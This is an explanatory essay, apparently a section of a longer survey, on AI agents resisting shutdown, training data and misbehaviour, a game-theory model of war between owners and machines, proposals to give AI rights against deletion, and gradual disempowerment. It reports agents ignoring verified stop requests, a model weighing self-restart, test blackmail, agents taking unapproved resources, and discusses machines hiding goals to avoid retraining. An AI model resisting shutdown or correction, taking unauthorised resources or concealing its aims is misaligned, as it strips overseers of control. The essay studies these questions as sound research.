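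Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent) across ten models. Two Gemini models took it 57 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was open and the policy clear, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. Where policy allowed the shortcut, agents used it less if it did not help with the task.

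These results suggest that agents took shortcuts because the shortcuts worked. In most cases they had tried the official procedure first. When the budget task was blocked, for instance, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits without the finance department's approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users. But their tasks were short and involved no real people or lasting consequences.

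The most recent large test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), covers newer models. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop and gave each model the conversation up to that point. They tested seven models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

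With that check available, models failed to comply on average in 0.8 per cent of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent of those based on real developers' sessions. Some individual rates were much higher. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download, ignored or put off 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop in the tests based on developers' sessions.

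Biyani and colleagues also tried the requests without a signature to check. In a separate test, they planted fake requests in files that the agents read, where the right response was to keep working. The results for command-line tasks show how hard it is to get both right:

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
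| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify the request and often carried on when it could not, which is roughly what an owner worried about hackers would want. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns, but it would also stop for almost anyone.

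When models carried on with command-line tasks after being told to stop, the most common reason they gave was suspicion of the request. In the developers' sessions, the most common reason was that the task came first. Some models checked the request's signature, learned that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Kimi K3 put off one shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi decided to work faster. A wish to survive is not among the main reasons Biyani and colleagues list, but many models gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

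Models were most likely to stop when the message said that the team that requested the work had cancelled it. The coffee calculation also predicts this, because a machine has no reason to fetch coffee that nobody wants any more.

OpenAI described a similar case at the company in October 2026, according to *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in the company's chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging to restart itself, but dropped the idea and instead saved notes for whoever took over, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this did not amount to misalignment, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents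 worse.

An assistant that expects an interruption and protects its work is useful, but the same skill would be dangerous if the owner were shutting the assistant down because something had gone wrong.

### Stories about rebellious AI

Anthropic now thinks its models blackmailed people in tests partly because of text they were trained on. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

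Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, though they also considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had taken place in ordinary chats, where the model had no tools. When it acted as an agent in an office intrigue, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, treating the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and doing what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

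Kutasov and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on new fiction in which AI systems behave well. The models misbehaved less in the tests, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

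This shows that stories can change how a model acts, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. To find out what effect the bad examples have, researchers have to add them as well.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Further training as assistants weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

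That is much stronger evidence that training text affects a model's behavior, though the models tested had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The extra documents were also synthetic, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of *The Matrix* from that of news reports or research papers. Much of the text about misaligned AI was written by people trying to prevent it. If Tice and colleagues are right, training a model on a careful article about why machines might resist shutdown could make it slightly more likely to resist.

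The Next Web suggests that this behavior can be read as the model continuing a familiar plot. A company whose email system sent the threat would have the same problem whatever the cause, so the explanation is more useful for finding a remedy. Owners do not have to remove every story about a rebellious robot from the training data if they can add enough other examples or teach the model how to behave when the plot is unfamiliar.

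Kutasov and colleagues had their best results with the second approach. Examples in which the model simply refused to misbehave, in situations much like the test, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the model explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma brought a similar improvement, though the conversations had little in common with the test.

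A low score on one of these tests may not mean that a model will behave well in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike those it was trained on, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

### What follows for more dangerous systems

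Thorstad expects even opponents of the wider argument to concede that some current AI systems resist shutdown, and that some future ones will too unless people intervene. He gives four reasons why the maths quiz does not show that they would resist shutdown in a catastrophe: nothing in the quiz could cause significant harm, it is one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the effect in other models.

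Later experiments have weakened some of these reasons. Agents also fail to stop during programming work, across different situations and instructions, although far less often than in the quiz. The least obedient model changes from one test to the next. When models could check a request, Grok 4.6 almost always complied, while Qwen and DeepSeek did worst. Gemini had the most trouble in *Instrumental Choices*. Clear instructions are not always enough, because some models refused to stop even after confirming who was asking.

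Thorstad's first reason holds up best. Of the experiments described here, only the fictional ones, such as the server room scenario, involve serious harm, and those are also where a model is most likely to be playing a part. In the realistic tests, the agents usually defended unfinished code. If a company's agents ignored 1 per cent of a million requests to stop, that would be 10,000 failures, but nearly all of them might be as harmless as a patch submitted late. No experiment has measured how often an agent would refuse to stop while knowingly doing great damage.

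He expects something like good sense to restrain machines in such cases. That expectation looks less safe given that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to help with a shutdown on the grounds that the shutdown was wrong. But it refused openly, so an owner can use another system or do the job by hand.

The results about verification are of more immediate concern. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, models that did not comply with a stop request citing a production emergency usually doubted that the request was genuine. A real emergency request may well look just as suspicious. It would arrive suddenly, perhaps from someone the agent had never dealt with, and the attacker or fault that made it necessary might also have disabled the signature system.

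## When owners and owned machines would come into open conflict

An AI agent that keeps working after its owner tells it to stop has disobeyed, but its owner can still cut the power. The fourth premise of the argument behind *The Matrix* requires open conflict, in which machines fight their owners and the owners fight back. Salib and Goldstein try to work out when this would happen using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They conclude that conflict is the likely result of present law, which treats AI systems as property. They think giving machines a few of the rights that companies already have could prevent it.

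### Which machines the model covers

The model covers machines that meet three conditions: their goals conflict with people's, they can reason strategically, and they have moderate power.

A slightly wrong goal is enough to bring a machine into conflict with its owners, and training can easily produce one. Developers rewarded one program for hitting balloons along the course of a boat race in a video game. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same balloons. Another program learned to gather apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

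Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. A machine without this ability might be easy to stop even if it had terrible goals, because it would not predict that anyone would switch it off. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems are already quite capable of strategic reasoning. They mention CICERO, a program from Meta that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by making alliances with people and then breaking them.

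The model covers machines of moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with a wide margin on either side. Such a machine has some chance of escaping or winning and some chance of losing everything. People can control a weak machine however much its goals differ from theirs, because it would lose if it attacked. A very strong machine could defeat everyone with little loss to itself, so people would have nothing to threaten it with and perhaps nothing to offer it, and no law would change what it did.

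Salib and Goldstein consider present systems weak, citing GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. Far more capable models have appeared since, but their owners can still switch them off.

### Why both sides attack

In the model, each side can either attack or hold back. Humans attack a machine by shutting it down, retraining it or controlling everything it does. A machine attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side tries to disable the other for good, because an opponent that recovers would retaliate. Holding back means leaving the other side alone. The table gives the machine's payoff first and the humans' second:

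| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Machine attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Machine holds back | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the machine gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the machine in both cases, and the same is true for the humans because the table is symmetrical. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a side that trusted the other's promise would gain 2,000 by breaking its own.

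The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects some assumptions about war. A successful attacker takes whatever the fighting leaves. Fighting destroys things, and it destroys more when both sides have prepared for it, so the total falls from 6,000 in peace to 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one. It is also better to strike than to wait to be struck.

Ownership helps produce these payoffs. A company owns all of its machine's time and earnings, so it loses whenever the machine spends time on its own goals. If a machine shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner gains by replacing it. The law allows this, and the police and courts would support the owner if the machine resisted. A machine that holds back can therefore expect its owner to delete or retrain it, which is why its payoff in the table is 0.

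The threat of punishment does not deter a machine that already expects to be deleted and owns nothing a court could take as a fine. B1-66ER was in this position when it killed its owner.

A company that replaces its machine with a better model keeps the profit but also puts other people at risk, because the old machine may attack anyone it expects to side with the company. The law thus lets one company make a decision that could start a war involving everyone.

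### A right to stay on

An obvious remedy would be to forbid owners to delete a machine or rewrite its goals without good reason, but still let them make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing the humans' attack with exploitation. If the humans exploit the machine and it obeys, the machine gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. That is more than the 1,000 the machine would get from a war and the 3,000 the humans would get by leaving it alone.

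This peace requires more than 4,000 to divide, because the machine needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and the humans need more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile. If a one-sided attack left only 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides.

Treating the machine better would also endanger the peace. If people stopped exploiting the machine and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by holding back.

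A machine would have good reason to doubt that the right would last, because its owner loses whatever the machine gains from it. An owner could also technically obey the law while leaving the old model almost no chips and giving the rest to a successor. And if machines are growing stronger every year, people may prefer to fight now rather than make larger concessions later. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power, which the historian Thucydides blamed for the Peloponnesian War.

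### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let machines make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The main contracts would be ordinary exchanges, such as a machine designing a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A court can enforce that kind of contract, but an agreement not to start a war would be worthless, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to enforce it.

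Without enforcement, even that sale would be a small prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer does best by taking the vaccine and not paying. Damages for breach of contract remove the temptation. Property rights let the machine keep its payment, and the right to sue protects it from people who would rather rob it than trade with it. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned.

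A machine could not use these rights if its owner could delete it at any moment, so the package has to include some protection against shutdown after all. In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan put a version of this point to Salib, who agreed that the machine would need something like a right not to have people simply turn it off. Trade gives people a reason to respect that right, because a machine that sells them vaccines is worth more to them running than deleted.

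Each trade brings each side only 3, but the gains accumulate, and after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001. The table then becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| Machine attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Machine trades | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

This count leaves out the 3,000 that each side could have had just by holding back. If that is included, trade has to add only a little more than 2,000, and 667 trades are enough.

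The machine now does better by trading if the humans trade. If they attack, however, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack is as stable as before. Trade removes the incentive to attack a peaceful opponent, but each side may still attack because it fears that the other will. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

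The more peace is worth, the less trust it requires. If peace is worth 5,001 to each side, a machine should trade only if it puts the chance of a human attack below about one in a thousand. At 6,000, it should trade if an attack is less likely than not, and at 10,000, it can accept a chance of up to five in six. Salib and Goldstein say that peace also passes a standard test for the less risky choice. With their other numbers, a value of "more than 5,000" is not quite enough, because peace passes only if it is worth more than 6,000.

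They would build trust by granting the rights early, while machines are still weak. People could take everything a weak machine produces, so paying it would be a costly and therefore believable sign that they intend to trade. They answer the worry that such rights could never be withdrawn by arguing that people would quickly unite to withdraw them if machines tried to seize power.

That reply makes the rights safer for people but less reassuring for machines. If all machines could lose their rights because of one machine's crime, a law-abiding machine would have to worry about what the others were planning. It might report them, or it might decide to attack before people turned on it as well.

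There is some evidence that trade makes people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all the traders in these studies were human, and even between humans trade sometimes fails to prevent war, as it did in 1914, when Britain and Germany were major trading partners.

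### More than two players

Treating all machines as one player is reasonable if they are copies of one model with the same goals. Salib and Goldstein add that the first AGI might discourage investment in any others. But if several companies build AGI at about the same time, their machines may have different goals. One machine might then report another's planned attack for a reward, and that risk would make attacking less attractive.

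People are even less like a single player. Giving machines rights would stop an owner from attacking them at will, but a hostile government could still ignore the law. A machine deciding whether to trade would have to judge the most dangerous humans as well as the ones it traded with.

Trade can also make some people poorer while people as a whole grow richer. In *The Animatrix*, Zero One has property, trade and a state of its own, but its exports ruin human industry and people attack it. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI could make workers' skills obsolete within years instead of decades. They hope AI will also help people adapt, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers.

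### Other payoffs

Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve. They mention two other possibilities, assurance and chicken, which differ in the order of the payoffs. The figures for these two games are illustrations:

| Game | Attack a peaceful opponent | Both hold back | Both attack | Hold back and suffer an attack | Stable outcomes |
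|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Both attack |
| Assurance | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Both hold back, or both attack |
| Chicken | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 | One attacks and the other gives in |

In the assurance game, war is so destructive that even a successful surprise attack leaves the attacker worse off than peace. The two sides can then live in peace without any change in the law if they trust each other. The stag hunt that trade creates is an assurance game.

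In the game of chicken, fighting back is worse than giving in. This could be true for a machine that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals. If the owner replaces it with a model that shares 80 per cent, the new model may still do some of what the old one wanted, so giving in is worth something to the old machine. If it is worth more than the 1,000 the machine would get from a war, the machine does better by letting its owner switch it off. The prediction of war is most convincing for a machine that values things its replacement would not pursue at all.

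Elsewhere in the article, Salib and Goldstein start from each side's chance of winning. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of taking the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent of the original resources to each side, and both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the humans instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 72 per cent to them and 8 per cent to the machine, which would still leave 20 per cent to bargain over.

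The bargain can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the humans think they have a 90 per cent chance and the machine thinks the odds are even, the humans will insist on at least 72 per cent of what exists and the machine on at least 40, a total of 112 per cent. Salib told Filan that wars come from conflicting estimates like these, not from uncertainty itself, so good tests of what AI systems can do would help prevent them. For the same reason, he and Goldstein would not give machines a general right to privacy.

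### When trade makes the machine stronger

A machine with an income can buy chips, weapons and political influence. It might trade peacefully for years while it could still lose a war, then attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. They argue that giving machines rights would still not make war more likely, because in their model war starts almost at once without those rights.

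But the later war could be much worse. Suppose people have an even chance of defeating the machine now and will have no chance once it has grown rich. Leaving aside the gains from trade and the damage from fighting, they should delay only if the peace is more likely than not to last.

Filan argued that if both sides can foresee the day when the machine will be strong enough to attack safely, people have a reason to strike before then. The machine then has a reason to strike even earlier, and repeating this reasoning gives both sides a reason to fight today. Salib said that people should be "medium worried" about this. His solution works only if trade could go on indefinitely, or if its end is too distant or uncertain to affect anyone's plans. For trade to continue, people must still have something the machine wants to buy.

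The count of 1,667 trades has the same problem. A side that attacks after that many trades keeps what it has earned, so its reason to hold back should be the value of the trades still to come. Those trades may be worth less than they seem, because something could end them. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance after every trade that the government will repeal the machine's rights. An endless series of trades, each worth 3, is then worth only 300 in total, so no number of them would outweigh the gain from attacking.

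Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. They would forbid a machine to improve its own abilities without human oversight, copy itself freely, or invest in weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power and hand over copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped the machine to gain power, even if the offence had not yet hurt anyone. A court could punish small offences with small fines, because a machine with property has something to lose. Such fines would be pointless against a machine that expects deletion anyway.

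People could also make sure that the machine would lose a lot in a war. A system for shutting down every copy of it would help even if it worked only some of the time. A way to wreck the production of advanced chips in an emergency would also help, because losing that production would hurt the machine more than it would hurt most people.

Enforcing the duties would require much of what owners already need. Somebody has to notice when a machine is secretly buying weapons, and the machine must be unable to stop the authorities from intervening. Rights give a machine less reason to break the rules, but they do not make it easier to catch.

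### Freedom or correction

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett supports the proposal and is especially concerned about deception. He expects the first machines with their own long-term goals to be too weak to seize power, so they would instead try to escape from their owners' computers or persuade people to give them more freedom. If owners retrain any machine that reveals such goals, machines have a reason to hide them. A machine legally free to pursue its goals could be open about them and offer people something in return.

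Barnett's example is a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it could own property, it could buy or manufacture them. Theft and fraud might bring in more for a while, but a machine of roughly human ability would risk imprisonment or deactivation, and then it would make no paperclips. Barnett would still keep some controls on machines and refuse them some rights. He also argues that people would lose little by freeing machines that turned out to share human goals, since those machines could give their income away.

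That underestimates how much harder it would be to correct a free machine. A machine can mean well and still be wrong, like the coffee robot that does not know about the drinker's heart condition. Its owner can switch it off, but might have to persuade a free robot or take it to court. Barnett's argument is stronger for machines whose goals clearly differ from people's, because their owners have less reason to expect cooperation.

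One commenter compared the proposal to preventing burglary by giving burglars the money. The commenter argued that wherever the law draws a line, some machines will want something it forbids and look for ways to get it. A machine does not get sick, so it might profit from secretly starting a pandemic. If developers can train machines not to want a pandemic, they should be able to train them not to want property either.

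Barnett replied that a well-designed legal system could make cooperation the better choice for most machines, whatever their goals. He made an exception for machines that value theft or harm for its own sake, which he expects to be rare. The commenter answered that human laws work because almost everyone, including police officers and judges, cares about fitting in. If nobody did, it would be hard to find anyone to trust with enforcing the laws. Barnett thinks people mostly learn to respect property and contracts because doing so works, and that machines in a similar position would do the same.

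The commenter's point about training suggests that people could also avoid war by building machines that accept correction. Such a machine would let people stop or retrain it even if that kept it from reaching its goal. In the first table, this training would subtract something from the machine's payoff whenever it attacks, like the weight on obedience in the coffee calculation. If it subtracts more than 2,000, the machine does better by holding back whatever the humans do. They can then switch it off and collect 5,000, their best outcome in the table, while the machine gets 0.

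Salib and Goldstein reply that nobody knows how to train machines this reliably. Developers reward behaviour, but they cannot directly choose the goal a machine learns or check what it is. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers, and this will work less well as machines do more things that people cannot evaluate. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise to forbid dangerous machines until better methods exist, but they doubt governments will manage it. Their proposal is meant for a world where such machines exist anyway.

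In recent tests, most models stopped when they could confirm that their operator had told them to, so training can evidently make models give some weight to obedience. But all the models were weak in Salib and Goldstein's sense, and none had much to gain by refusing. The tests do not show whether models would still obey if they could gain more from a successful revolt.

Developers could try both approaches for a time. Salib told Filan that companies could still be required to train machines to behave well and test them before release. But once a machine is strong enough to resist, he regards complete control over it as a hostile move. A test is also dangerous if the company will switch off or retrain any machine that fails. Salib would use lighter monitoring to catch machines that break the law. He would also base a machine's duties on its test results; for example, a machine that seemed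 too focused on paperclips might have to report its metal purchases.

Companies would also need a reason to build machines that are free to leave. Salib suggested that a machine might owe its maker 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had earned an agreed multiple of their money. Without an arrangement like this, he expects companies to stop building these machines or to move to a country where they can still own them.

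The hardest moment may come during training, because a machine could become strong enough to resist before its developers have finished correcting its goals. The developers would want to keep training it, which counts as an attack in Salib and Goldstein's model. Filan suggested that the company might let that machine go and continue training a copy, but the copy might also refuse. Salib said he had not thought much about this problem, but when in doubt, he and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late.

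## Losing control without a revolt

Salib and Goldstein's model of war requires machines whose goals conflict with people's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to machines that never fight anyone and do not care whether they survive. Companies, governments and consumers would hand one task after another to machines that did it better or more cheaply, until people had little influence on the economy or the state. Butler expected something similar in 1863. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds an explanation of why institutions serve people and why they might stop.

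### Why institutions serve people

Almost anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it work mostly for money. Customers can pay because most of them do useful work themselves. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe the modern economy as mainly people producing things for other people.

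People influence this system deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or vote for new regulations. They also influence it without trying, because an economy that runs on human labour has to keep workers fed, trained and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

If machines do most of the work, most people lose their wages or earn no more than the machines cost. Unless they have another income, they buy less, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. The shift away from human workers may begin before the machines are ready, because few students will spend years training for a job they expect a machine to take. Employers will then run short of skilled people and need the machines sooner.

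States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator depends on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991 a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed the same week. Automated forces would remove that check, and automated surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

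Automation can make a government richer while making it less dependent on its workers for revenue. Suppose a country taxes income from labour at 40 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. If workers earn $60 of every $100, they pay $24 in tax and owners pay $8. If automation cuts the workers' share to $30, they pay $12 and owners pay $14. The state then collects $26 from every $100 instead of $32, and more than half of it comes from owners. But if the economy has doubled in the meantime, total revenue has risen from $32 to $52.

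In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model a smaller change of this kind in the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent. The budget deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of output if public services keep up with demand, but shrinks if governments hold services at their present level. Neither result is a crisis, but a government that closes the gap by taxing capital more will depend even more on the people who own the machines.

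Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so need their citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, cheap fuel and health care. Their citizens have lived fairly comfortably but with little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so resource income alone does not determine whether citizens keep political power. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and no state has yet had to manage entirely without workers.

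The argument also applies to culture. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with them. Machines that write for one another could keep such an idea going without any healthy believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts entered the text that later models learned from, and models from other companies were easy to push into the same role.

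### How one loss leads to another

Institutions may fail to correct one another. If wages disappear, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. And people who are fond of their AI companions may oppose restrictions on the companies that provide them.

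Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than ever but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms:

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or state payments but direct little of what the economy does | People cannot afford necessities, although the economy is growing |
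| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to write and apply the law | The state pursues its own power and treats people as a nuisance |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins | People cannot follow the culture around them, and it may manipulate them |

A relative loss of income can become an absolute loss when people need something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose total income grows a hundredfold while the human share of it falls from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. People then have five times as much income as before, but if the price of land also rises a hundredfold, their income buys only a twentieth as much land. People who already own land are safe. Those who rent may be unable to afford a home, even though they can choose from far more films and medicines than before.

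### An off switch that costs too much

People who saw this happening could try to take the work back, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why they might not. Managers who refuse to rely on AI lose business to competitors who use it. Once machines set the pace, only more machines can keep up. People then lose the skills they would need to run things themselves, and halting the machines would eventually cut off their own livelihoods. The paper compares this dependence to reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

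Dependence on AI could build up in a power grid, for example. Operators have to match supply to demand from second to second, and they keep spare power stations in case they get it wrong. Suppose an AI system forecasts demand so well that a company can cut its spare capacity from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The company closes its oldest plants, and bills fall. Millions of households install batteries and car chargers that respond to prices every few seconds, and only the AI system can coordinate them. The experienced controllers retire, and the company doesn't replace them.

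In the first year, switching the system off would cost $100 million in extra fuel. Ten years later, it would cause blackouts costing $20 billion. If engineers found a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would do $50 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $5 billion. In the first year, the company should switch the system off at once, but ten years later it would lose more by doing so than by taking the risk. The switch works throughout, and the system has never tried to protect or disable it.

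The company may still be able to replace the system with a competitor's, just as Butler's contemporaries could replace a single engine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People routinely delegate decisions, but this becomes permanent disempowerment only when they have lost every realistic means of changing the arrangement. By that standard, the grid is out of control only if nobody can repair or replace the system either.

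Regulators could also make every company keep spare plants and train crews to run the grid by hand. Such precautions cost money every year and help only in an emergency, so a company under pressure would be tempted to drop them. A rule that binds all its competitors removes much of that temptation. Armies have no such regulator, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a force without AI would be no match for one that had it, so governments would feel obliged to rely on automated defences.

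### Would the owners still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the loss of human wages does not put machines in charge. People own the machines, so the income that used to go to workers goes to the owners, who can have AI systems invest it for them. Even if machines earned wages, competition between copies could keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. Davidson therefore expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to end up with power. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though developers have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned machines.

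Kulveit replied to the post that owners might keep their titles but lose their power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King no longer decides what to collect or how to spend it. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the institution while its leader keeps only a formal role. Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs had good reason to give way without a fight. The example therefore fits a takeover by force at least as well as a gradual loss of control.

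A better reply to Davidson concerns property. People who live entirely on investments depend on the state to protect those investments. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone nobody will hire cannot.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop selling those that give unwelcome warnings, and officials choose systems that justify what they are already doing. Each machine gives its users what they ask for, and nobody is warned that the system as a whole is going wrong. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because owners have strong reasons to want the truth and there are few enough of them to coordinate.

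People who own no shares might find rule by a few hundred machine owners little better than rule by machines. But humans would still be in charge, and the fourth premise of the argument behind *The Matrix* is that the owners lose control. Davidson's objection is therefore a serious problem for that premise, even if his own forecast is almost as grim.

### Would people push back?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for showing society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that models learn from. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.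 Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost their work or autonomy to it. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect its development, which may come before that AI exists.

He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. This is a little unfair, since they also discuss whether institutions could restrain one another. But they deal with revolt in a few lines, and their argument relies on automated security forces suppressing it. A government has to build those forces before it can use them.

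The outcome may depend on when people resist. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made breaking textile machines a capital offence, and the machines stayed in use. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, because the studios could not yet make their programmes without them. People have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, but that is also when the danger looks most remote.

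Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and fix it with AI's help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, by contrast, that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have given up authority. Which view is right probably depends on the kind of loss. Mass unemployment would be obvious within months. But if a minister stopped weighing an AI system's advice and simply approved all of it, the change could go unnoticed because the signed documents would look the same.

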